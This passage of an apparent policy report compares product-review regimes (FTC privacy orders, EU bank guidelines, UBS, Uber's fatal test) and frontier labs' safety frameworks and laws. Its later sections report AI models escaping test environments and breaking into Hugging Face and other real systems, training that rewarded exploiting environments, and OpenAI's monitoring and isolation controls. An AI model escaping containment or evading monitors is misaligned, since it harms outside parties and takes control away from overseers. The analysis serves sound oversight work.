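The Facebook order requires the closer review for any new product or practice. This avoids the main weakness of Google's ethics rules in early 2023, which made review compulsory only for certain kinds of work. Calling a product an experiment shouldn't exempt it, because the duty applies before the company implements a product or practice, whether or not it calls that a launch.

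### Who checks, and what they can see

An outside assessor judges whether the privacy program works. Facebook chooses the assessor, but an FTC official has to approve the choice, and only a majority of a board committee of independent directors can remove the assessor. The first report covers the program's first six months, and assessments continue every two years for 20 years. The assessor may not rely mainly on what management says.

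Every quarter the company must also send its chief executive and the assessor the reports on riskier products and a list of all its privacy decisions. The FTC can ask for a copy. Meta's 2025 changes gave product teams the final decision in many privacy disputes. The order requires the company to record the outcome of the review, such as a rejection, for each product it releases, so the FTC, but not the public, could find out how often product teams launched against their reviewers' advice.

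If Meta makes 30,000 privacy decisions a year, each quarterly list has 7,500 entries. The assessor gets the list 21 days before the board committee meets. At five minutes an entry, reading the files would take 625 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work for five people.

The order also has two gaps that matter for new products. It requires a decision but doesn't specify who must make it or require that a rejection stop the launch. It also covers only personal information. Meta's plan to open its headsets to ten-year-olds should have led to one of the longer reports, because the order lists products for minors. But that report would have covered what data the company collected from the children, not which strangers they would meet.

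### What the orders achieved

The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, examined Facebook's program between October 2020 and April 2021. It found the main elements in place but said "substantial additional work" was necessary, according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. The public version leaves out the findings on product reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether new products fared worse than old ones. One problem that did become public, reported in MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, was that Facebook still needed to "fully establish and mature" independent standards and oversight.

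Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) stressed that Protiviti had also called the program "appropriately comprehensive" and had assessed only its first six months. Meta said it had since assigned more than 800 engineers to rebuild parts of its systems to protect data better. In a letter accompanying the assessment, Facebook called the order "a watershed moment" and said it had completely redesigned its privacy program instead of adding to the old one. It seems very unlikely that Facebook would have rebuilt the program then without the order, though a company writing to its regulator has reason to praise the regulator's order.

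Comparing different reviews inside the same company gives better evidence. When Google was preparing its chatbot Bard, its policy required privacy review for all projects, while ethics review of most products was voluntary. At Meta, privacy review was compulsory for every new product, while the civil-rights team was still piloting its framework. In both companies, the review required by an outside order had the widest scope. Privacy laws in Europe and elsewhere also encouraged broad privacy review, so the orders were not the only cause.

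A review can have wide scope and still miss problems. In December 2017, with the 2012 order in force, Facebook released Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. It promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. The FTC says coding errors broke that promise in group chats and video calls at various times between June 2018 and July 2019. Because of one error, safeguards in the children's app failed to block unapproved contacts when someone using the ordinary Messenger app added them to a video call already under way. Meta's formal response to the agency describes two technical errors that the company disclosed itself. A reviewer who tested the children's app alone could easily have missed the video-call error, since part of the cause was in an older product.

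A determined owner can also ignore an order. Twitter was under an FTC privacy order in November 2022, when it reportedly released paid verification without the usual security and privacy review.

### The proposal to stop Meta's launches

In May 2023 the FTC proposed a much tougher order. The *Proposed Decision and Order* would bar Meta from introducing any new or modified product, service or feature unless the assessor's latest report showed no material gaps in the privacy program. If the report showed gaps, launches would stop until the assessor confirmed in writing that Meta had fixed them all. The proposal exempted security fixes and code repairs. It also exempted products meant only to protect people's data, if Meta gave 30 days' notice and the assessor approved.

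*FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data*, a critical legal commentary from 2023, objected that the rule would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" at the company. It calls the provision extraordinary, with some reason, because the test applies to the program rather than the product. A weakness in how Meta supervises outside app developers could delay a new font on Instagram, while a harmful chatbot could launch if the program was in good order. Meta would also have had to delay some safety improvements, such as a switch that lets parents turn off an AI companion, which would not have qualified for the exemption because protecting data isn't its sole purpose.

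The rule would also put great pressure on the assessor, whom Meta selects, because a single finding of a "material" gap could halt every launch. Some assessors would look more carefully, while others would classify fewer gaps as material.

Less noticed parts of the proposal fit the problem of new products better:

- Meta would keep a list of product changes and explain why each one did or didn't get a privacy review, which would let the assessor look for products that had escaped.
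- Reviewers would examine a feature both alone and as part of the larger product, as the Messenger Kids errors suggest they should.
- Meta would check within 60 days of release whether the safeguards worked, and add any that were missing within 90.
- The definition of harm would grow to include discrimination, emotional distress and damage to mental health, if they resulted from the use of personal data.
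- Products that Meta acquired with another company would count as new.

None of this has taken effect. Later that month Meta asked the federal court that had approved the 2020 settlement to stop the agency from reopening it. The court refused, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in May 2025 and sent the case back, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). The two sides filed new briefs between February and May 2026. The government argues that Meta settled knowing that the law lets the agency modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer has told the judge that only the court has authority over the settlement. The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, three and a half years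 after the proposal. In that time Meta had released several generations of AI products under the 2020 rules.

### How banks approve a new product

Bank regulators treat a new product as a risk to the bank itself. In its *Guidelines on internal governance* (2021), the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, expects every bank to have a written policy for approving new products, which the bank's board-level management body must approve. The policy covers new products, services and markets, significant changes to existing ones, and unusual transactions.

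The bank writes its own definition of "new," which gives it some room to exclude products from review. The guidelines limit that freedom by letting the risk management function, which is outside the business, send a supposedly minor change through the full approval process for new products. At the hypothetical messaging company, the same power would let a reviewer object when the chatbot group listed its bot on the intake form as a feature of the old app.

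Before deciding whether to approve a product, the bank must work out how to price it, account for it and comply with the law, and how it would affect the bank's capital. Risk and compliance staff take part in the approval, assessing how the product would behave under several scenarios and whether the bank's controls would be adequate. The bank must name the business unit and individuals responsible in its decision.

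The guidelines also say that a bank should not start a new activity until it has the resources to understand and manage the risks. A bank that follows this rule delays a launch when it has too few reviewers, while technology companies normally shorten the review.

The bank rules do not give risk staff an outright veto over each product, and smaller banks may apply them in a simpler form. How well the rules work depends on whether the people judging a product recognize what they don't understand about it.

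### UBS and the mortgages it thought were safe

The Swiss bank UBS lost $18.7 billion on the American housing market in 2007. Its unusually frank *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008) explains how. UBS already had a process for approving new business, so its losses show what such a process can miss. The European guidelines came later, and would not govern a Swiss parent company in any case.

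Some of the losses came from a new hedge-fund unit, Dillon Read Capital Management. UBS announced it in 2005 and moved traders and positions into it from the investment bank. The unit belonged to the asset management division and was supposed to attract outside investors, but it mostly traded with UBS's own money. UBS closed it in May 2007, after a first-quarter loss of about 150 million Swiss francs, and returned its positions to the investment bank, where they kept losing value. By the end of the year they accounted for about 16% of the mortgage losses, or roughly $3 billion.

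About two-thirds of the losses came from a desk inside the investment bank. A consultant hired by UBS had reported that the bank trailed its rivals in bond trading, and mortgages were one of the areas where it set out to catch up. The desk bought mortgage bonds and packaged them into collateralized debt obligations, securities divided into layers that absorb losses in turn. It kept large amounts of the safest layer, known as super senior. UBS held almost no super senior securities in February 2006 and about $50 billion of them by September 2007.

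Risk staff saw these positions and thought they were safe. They relied on the rating agencies' top grade without studying the underlying home loans closely. The bank's statistical models used five years of prices from when the housing market was mostly healthy. For many positions, the desk had also bought protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS treated those positions as fully hedged, so they almost disappeared from its measures of risk.

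The traders had little reason to correct this. They could borrow from the bank cheaply, buy securities that paid slightly more and count the difference as profit. Their bonuses rose with that profit and depended little on the risk, so they had much the same incentive as a product group in a hurry to launch.

A check at the start would probably not have been enough. A reviewer might reasonably have approved the first $100 million of super senior positions, since losing all of it would hardly have hurt a bank the size of UBS. The positions grew to 500 times that amount, which threatened the bank. Rules for new products usually depend on whether a product differs in kind from earlier ones, but UBS also needed a size limit that would trigger another review of an approved product. A technology company could likewise repeat its review when a test grows from a thousand users to a million.

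A business inside an established division can also escape control. UBS lost about four times as much through a desk inside its existing investment bank as through the hedge-fund unit, which was new and separate.

### Uber's fatal test drive

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

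The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system predicted a collision, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms.

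Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was watching a show on a phone. Several months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Each of these choices had a plausible reason. False alarms cause sudden stops, which are dangerous, and two braking systems can interfere with each other. But together the choices left one person's attention as the only real protection for a pedestrian in the road. People were assigned to write the software and to schedule the operators, but apparently nobody was responsible for considering both.

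Uber's self-driving group, a separate unit inside a ride-hailing company, had no safety division at the time, no safety manager responsible for assessing risks, and no formal safety plan. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB concluded that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to a weak safety culture.

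The NTSB also blamed Arizona for insufficient oversight. The state didn't require companies to submit a safety plan before testing, and the federal government only invited them to publish assessments of their own safety, which it did not evaluate. The NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory and having the federal road safety agency judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The agency's review is as important as the requirement to file, because Uber could have filed an assessment that listed its operators as a safeguard without mentioning that hardly anyone checked on them.

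Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two operators in each car and monitored them more closely. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second wait. It also created the safety department it had lacked and set up an outside advisory board. Most of these measures were available before the crash. In 2020 Uber agreed to sell the self-driving business to a rival, Aurora.

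### What made review reach new products

The table compares the outside rules with what Uber had in place before the crash.

| | Facebook's 2020 privacy order | EU guidelines for banks | Uber's tests in Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every new or changed product that uses personal data | New products and significant changes, as the bank defines them | No rule required a safety review |
| Information | Written risk assessment, with quarterly files for an outside assessor | Risk and compliance staff assess several scenarios | Recordings of operators that supervisors rarely checked |
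| Authority | The company must record a decision, but reviewers get no veto | Risk staff take part in approval and can demand a full review | No safety manager to object |
| Capacity | A responsible officer, but no minimum number of reviewers | No launch until the bank can manage the risks | No safety division |

The Facebook order has the best scope rule because it makes novelty itself a reason for closer review. The bank guidelines do more to give reviewers authority and capacity. Neither would be enough alone, because the reviewer under the Facebook order may have no power to stop a product, and which products a bank's risk staff review depends partly on the bank's own definition of a new product.

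Letting reviewers decide what counts as new is probably the easiest of these features for a technology company to copy, since it needs no new law and little money. It would have helped at Google, where the company chose a label that seems to have determined what Bard's reviewers could say.

Rules that required a company to show it had a process tended to produce paperwork. Facebook's 2012 order required a privacy program, and seven years later the government said the program had been inadequate all along. UBS had an approval process and risk reports, but the reports treated its most dangerous positions as nearly riskless. Documents are more useful when someone with different interests reads them and can act on them. The list of rejected safeguards in Facebook's order could work this way if the assessor or the agency follows it up.

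The size of the penalty also affects whether anyone takes the rule seriously. In the earlier example, a product group saved $12 million by skipping a six-week review and bore a quarter of any loss to the company. A $16,000 fine would not change the group's decision. But a 1% chance of another $5 billion settlement would cost it $12.5 million on average, slightly more than it would save.

In all three cases, the outside rules followed a particular kind of harm and cover only that kind. Privacy orders protect data, and bank rules mainly protect the bank. A chatbot that flirts with a thirteen-year-old could pass a privacy review, and it would pass a bank's review as long as it was profitable.

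### What compulsory review costs

The most obvious drawback of review is delay. If a useful product is held up for six weeks, people go without it for that time. With self-driving cars, delay could eventually lead to more deaths if the cars prove safer than human drivers. But Uber's nine-month pause is a poor measure of the delay caused by review, because the company was building the safety system it should have had from the start. A review that ran alongside the engineering would have taken much less time.

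Compulsory review also takes up experts' attention. Facebook's order applies to every modified product, however small the change, so reviewers have to go through thousands of harmless updates to find the few that matter. This helps explain why Meta wanted to automate the work. The order reduces the burden by requiring a longer report only when a product presents a material risk, but someone still has to decide which products do.

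Large companies can bear fixed costs more easily. A review program that costs $10 million a year is under 0.02% of Meta's 2025 profit, but half the revenue of a startup with $20 million in revenue. A rule that imposed the same program on both would protect Meta from competition, whether or not it helped users. The European guidelines scale their requirements to a bank's size and complexity, which is meant to avoid this problem. But size is an imperfect guide to danger, since a single car from Uber's self-driving group killed someone.

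The FTC's orders have the opposite effect, because they bind only the companies that the agency has caught. Google and Meta must review new products for privacy under 20-year orders, but a startup can release a similar first product without that duty. Character, a chatbot startup founded by two former Google researchers, entered the market under no such order.

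## What frontier labs' safety frameworks cover and what they leave out

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, began publishing their own rules for reviewing new models in 2023. These safety frameworks explain how a lab tests its models for severe risks and what it must do in response to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists twelve companies that had published one.

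Unlike the privacy orders and bank guidelines, which start from a product, the frameworks mostly start from a model, and a lab can put one model into dozens of products.

### What triggers a review

A framework's main tool is the capability threshold, a description of something dangerous a model might be able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The lab tests how close the model is to the threshold and must add stronger safeguards if the model reaches it.

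OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI sets these thresholds for an area only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not achievable without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to fix. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't meet these criteria.

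OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company hasn't already addressed. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release and any AI agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even if only employees use it. It also lists a significant new feature on an old model, if the feature means the earlier safety reports no longer apply. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides doubtful cases.

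Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a new model more precisely. Two versions are the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Google does a full assessment before a new model's first external release. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. It can skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, with the agreement of "the appropriate governance function," which the framework doesn't name.

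Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on scheduled reports. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier.

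A regular report can catch risks that build up through many small changes, none of which would trigger a review by itself. But a product released just after one report could be in use for six months before the next. More frequent reviews would shorten that gap, but in 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because staff on the shorter schedule had to keep running tests when they could have been improving them.

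| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, April 2025 | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
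| New model | Review before release | Extra analysis if significantly more capable | Full assessment before first external release |
| Update to an old model | Review if the gain is unexpectedly large | Extra analysis if significantly more capable | Full assessment if gains are material and could change the risk |
| New product on an unchanged model | Review if earlier reports no longer apply | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |
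| Use inside the company | Agents that substantially advance the state of the art | Models with significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks | High-risk uses, such as automating AI research |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed governance function |

OpenAI has the best rule for new products because it is the only one of the three to list new features as a reason for another review. But someone has to notice that an old report no longer fits the product, and the people who know most about a feature are the ones building it.

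Reviewers at OpenAI also can't stop a release on their own. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on releases, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's changelog.

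An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the second version clearer than the first but argued that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it mostly doesn't say how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. The same objection applies to Google's promise to reduce risk to "an acceptable level."

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. The rewritten policy it published in February 2026 no longer contains this unconditional commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

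Anthropic argues in the new policy that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while less careful labs continued, those labs would set the pace of development, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

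Anthropic still commits to delaying models in two cases, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will hold its own back until it can make a strong case that it is safe. It will also hold its model back if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Neither commitment applies in the most likely kind of race, in which several labs are at a similar stage and some are careless. In April, Anthropic added that it might still pause in other circumstances.

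Readers disagreed about how much had changed. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional, which made the switch to a conditional one "massive." Anthropic supports the commenter by describing the old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same."

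It is harder to say whether the change was wise. A lab that pauses alone takes on all the disadvantages of the delay but gets only part of the benefit, as does a product group that holds a review. A promise that executives would break under pressure may also be worse than none, because outsiders would rely on it. But a firm rule helps reviewers. A safety researcher who could once cite the policy as the reason a model had to wait may now have to win an argument about what competitors are doing, and executives usually know more about that.

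Any lab can make Anthropic's argument, and the other two frameworks allow it. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. Google considers competitors' released models when judging whether a risk is acceptable. Unlike the other two, Anthropic requires both its board and the trust to approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in its decision to proceed.

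### What a product adds to a model

A product can make a reviewed model more dangerous without changing the model at all.

Tools let an AI system act on its mistakes. A chatbot can only recommend deleting the wrong folder, but an agent with access to the computer can delete it. With memory, an agent that stores a malicious instruction from a web page may follow it weeks later in an unrelated task. A companion chatbot can also use what a lonely person confided months earlier to keep them talking.

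Autonomy multiplies small risks. Suppose a model takes a harmful step once in every 10,000, and that each step is independent of the others. The chance of at least one harmful step in *n* steps is

*1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ*

If a model has an independent 0.01% chance of failing at each reply or step, the chance of at least one failure is 0.05% in a conversation with five replies and 18% in an agent task with 2,000 steps. A person reads each reply in the conversation before acting on it, but there may be nobody reading the agent's steps as it works.

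A younger audience can create a child safety problem even if a chatbot's replies stay the same. A romantic reply that the chatbot gives to an adult, for example, would be a child safety problem if it went to a thirteen-year-old.

The labs partly address this by testing the model under worse conditions than any planned product would create. OpenAI tests with the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests. Google also tests with added tools and computing power, to anticipate systems that people will build later. If a model with every available tool can't help make a weapon, adding one of those tools to a product shouldn't change the result. OpenAI still treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

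This approach works much better for assessing weapons risks than for assessing the risks of people's relationships with a model. For example, testing whether a model can design a pathogen doesn't show how a year of daily conversation with the model affects a teenager.

### One companion app under three frameworks

Suppose a lab released a model in January after finding it below every threshold. In June a new group at the lab uses the same model, unchanged, to build a companion for teenagers. The companion remembers everything for a year, starts conversations, browses the web and can shop with a parent's card.

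Under OpenAI's framework, the group could argue that memory and shopping don't bring the model any closer to making a weapon, hacking a hardened network or automating AI research. The model's earlier capabilities report would still apply, so the companion wouldn't need another review. If someone disagreed, the Safety Advisory Group would decide. Even if it ordered a review, the reviewers would be looking for harm to thousands of people through one of those three routes, so a chatbot that encouraged one teenager's eating disorder would not count.

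Under Anthropic's policy, the companion wouldn't trigger an extra analysis, because the lab hasn't released a more capable model. The next Risk Report would cover the model along with all the others. It would have to describe the safeguards and any notable changes to them, but only as they relate to catastrophic risks.

Google's framework comes closest to covering the danger because it has a threshold for harmful manipulation, though Google calls it exploratory. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions, with large-scale harm. A companion with a year of memories might well be more persuasive than the same model in a short test. But Google would treat June's companion as the same model, and would reassess it only if someone counted the memory as a meaningful new capability.

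The result changes if the new group builds an agent that works inside customers' computer networks for days at a time. OpenAI's rule on agents would probably cover it, and its rule on new features might too. Google would have to decide whether the model had gained an ability or the product only used an existing one. Anthropic could still wait for its next Risk Report unless it considered the underlying model significantly more capable.

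All three companies have other rules for less extreme harms. Anthropic mentions its usage policy, OpenAI mentions its research on emotional well-being, and Google mentions its wider responsibility practices, which include a risk evaluation before every launch. Keeping a framework for catastrophes short is reasonable, since reviewers looking for everything may miss the worst harms. But an executive could truthfully say that an AI companion complied with the lab's safety framework even if nobody had examined how it affects teenagers.

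### Two earlier disputes

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document describing a model's test results and limits. Google said it had tested the model and called the release experimental, as it had with Bard. It published a short card about three weeks later and more detail after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments that it and 15 other companies had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was meeting the commitments.

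The dispute was about disclosure, so it doesn't show that Google skipped a safety test. Google's current framework would probably not exempt a similar release from assessment, because the model would be available to the public rather than only to a small group of trusted testers. But the framework sets no deadline for publishing the results.

The other dispute concerned the review itself, as Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. OpenAI adopted the first version of its framework in December 2023, and the current version covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. The framework doesn't bind a partner that already has the model, and neither does a joint board if one partner can go ahead without its approval.

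### When tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also entered other outside systems. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a Next Web article about OpenAI's technical report, says an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet in late May. An alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. According to the report, training had also sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment.

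Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models entered real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

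OpenAI did not scrutinize its test environments as closely as its products. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, namely models in use by employees and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every test and training run that used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model behind the breach because OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities.

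The framework allowed this gap. It covers releases, some agents used internally, and models still in development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest they could pose a severe risk. A model in development doesn't meet that condition if OpenAI underestimates it. Yet OpenAI had warned in the framework 15 months earlier that a model able to get around isolation or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk.

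Testing can also be more dangerous than release. A proper test of hacking ability requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse to hack and has the tools to do it, while customers get a version that refuses many such requests. Labs should therefore review the test version more carefully than the customer version, at least for models that can act on their own.

Anthropic's and Google's frameworks have a similar gap. Both cover some internal use, but Google defines internal deployment as a release to its own employees, and a test may not count as one. Anthropic also plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI check the records for problems, including concerning behavior by its models. That would cover tests even if no one called them deployments.

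After the breach, OpenAI paused work that let advanced models run code or reach the internet, then restarted it piece by piece under stricter isolation. It now requires monitoring for all tests with tools, and for the reinforcement learning stage of training, if the model is at least as capable as one called Sol. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. In June, by contrast, an evaluation had continued after an alert.

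The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This gives OpenAI an incentive to define the monitored group narrowly, so it helps that the company set the boundary in advance.

Outsiders have examined only part of what happened. METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June, which raise the most questions about review, came before that period.

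That August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that a second model, Astra, which had no part in the breach, had reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Besides its two-week pause in training, OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold, but it let some work on Astra continue under its strictest controls. Whether this complied depends on whether those controls count as the required safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still planning the update when it discovered that Astra might already have done so.

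In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. This is a better starting point than a rule that applies only from release, because it covers testing separately.

### What the laws add

Four laws now turn parts of these voluntary systems into duties, or soon will:

| Law | In force | Main triggers | What the developer must do |
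|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model; a critical safety incident | Publish a framework and a report on each such model; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Having over $500 million in revenue; a critical safety incident | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
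| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | The calendar, for audits | Get an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | Offering a model with "systemic risk" in the EU; a serious incident | Assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents |

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI uses a document other than its *Preparedness Framework* for this purpose. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe. A broken promise in the *Preparedness Framework* might therefore not violate the California law. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

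The legal document is broader in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths. It also covers manipulation, although OpenAI says that its approach to manipulation is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The most useful trigger for reporting on new products comes from the EU's rules. For models subject to those rules, OpenAI says it will update its safety report when a model's use, or its integration into the company's systems, materially increases risk. An agent built on an unchanged model could meet that condition. The same agent might not trigger California's duty to publish a report, which applies to new or substantially modified models. The teenage companion would probably trigger neither, since its likely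 harms are not catastrophic.

California requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. But its definition of a critical safety incident fits last summer's break-ins poorly. Most of the definition's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and not if it happens in an evaluation designed to produce that behavior. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test still counts as such an evaluation once the model escapes onto the internet.

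A similar argument in Europe concerns the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. OpenAI had not released the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, so the EU's reporting rules may not apply, according to The Next Web. Some lawyers think the exemption puts pre-release tests beyond the law altogether.

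The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions," which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition doesn't describe an accidental escape very well, even one that reached Hugging Face's real systems. The exemption's purpose is a better guide. It lets researchers experiment without the paperwork that a product needs, which makes sense while the experiment can affect only the people running it. That reason no longer applies once a model is inside another company's network, though a court might still follow the text.

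The European Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

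## Changes to safety teams at frontier labs in 2026

A safety framework depends on the staff who run the tests and argue about the results. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety staff under the same executive as the researchers who build its models, while Google moved a team that assesses its models out of the lab that makes them.

### OpenAI merges safety with research

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became its head of safety systems in 2024. In July 2026 the company merged safety and research under a new vice president, and Heidecke was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Mia Glaese now leads both areas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told WIRED that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

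This is the usual argument for embedding reviewers, and it is a good one as far as information goes.

The effect on authority is harder to predict. When separate executives run safety and research, a serious disagreement will probably reach the chief executive. If one executive runs both, that person can settle it alone, and nobody more senior may hear that safety staff wanted a delay. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group offers some protection, but it can advise only on disputes that reach it.

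OpenAI had broken up safety teams before. In 2024, it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, and its AGI Readiness team. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, but according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarized by Tech Brew, the team got only about 1% to 2%. Superalignment still had well-known leaders and a public mission, so an organization chart would have given a misleading picture of its capacity.

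### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shut the team down at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

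*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives accounts from both the *Financial Times* and OpenAI. The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI's denial appeared.

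Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, but disagree about whether the people doing it still form a team. Three specialists with the same boss could share staff, meet every day and write a joint assessment of each model, or they could work separately and rarely speak. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle which is closer to the truth.

Somebody needs to consider each model as a whole. The three subjects are the ones OpenAI's framework covers. Specializing by subject makes sense for known dangers, since a biologist can judge a pathogen test better than a generalist can, but no one is clearly responsible for a danger that falls between or outside the subjects. Meta took a similar risk when it replaced its general Responsible Innovation team with teams for specific issues.

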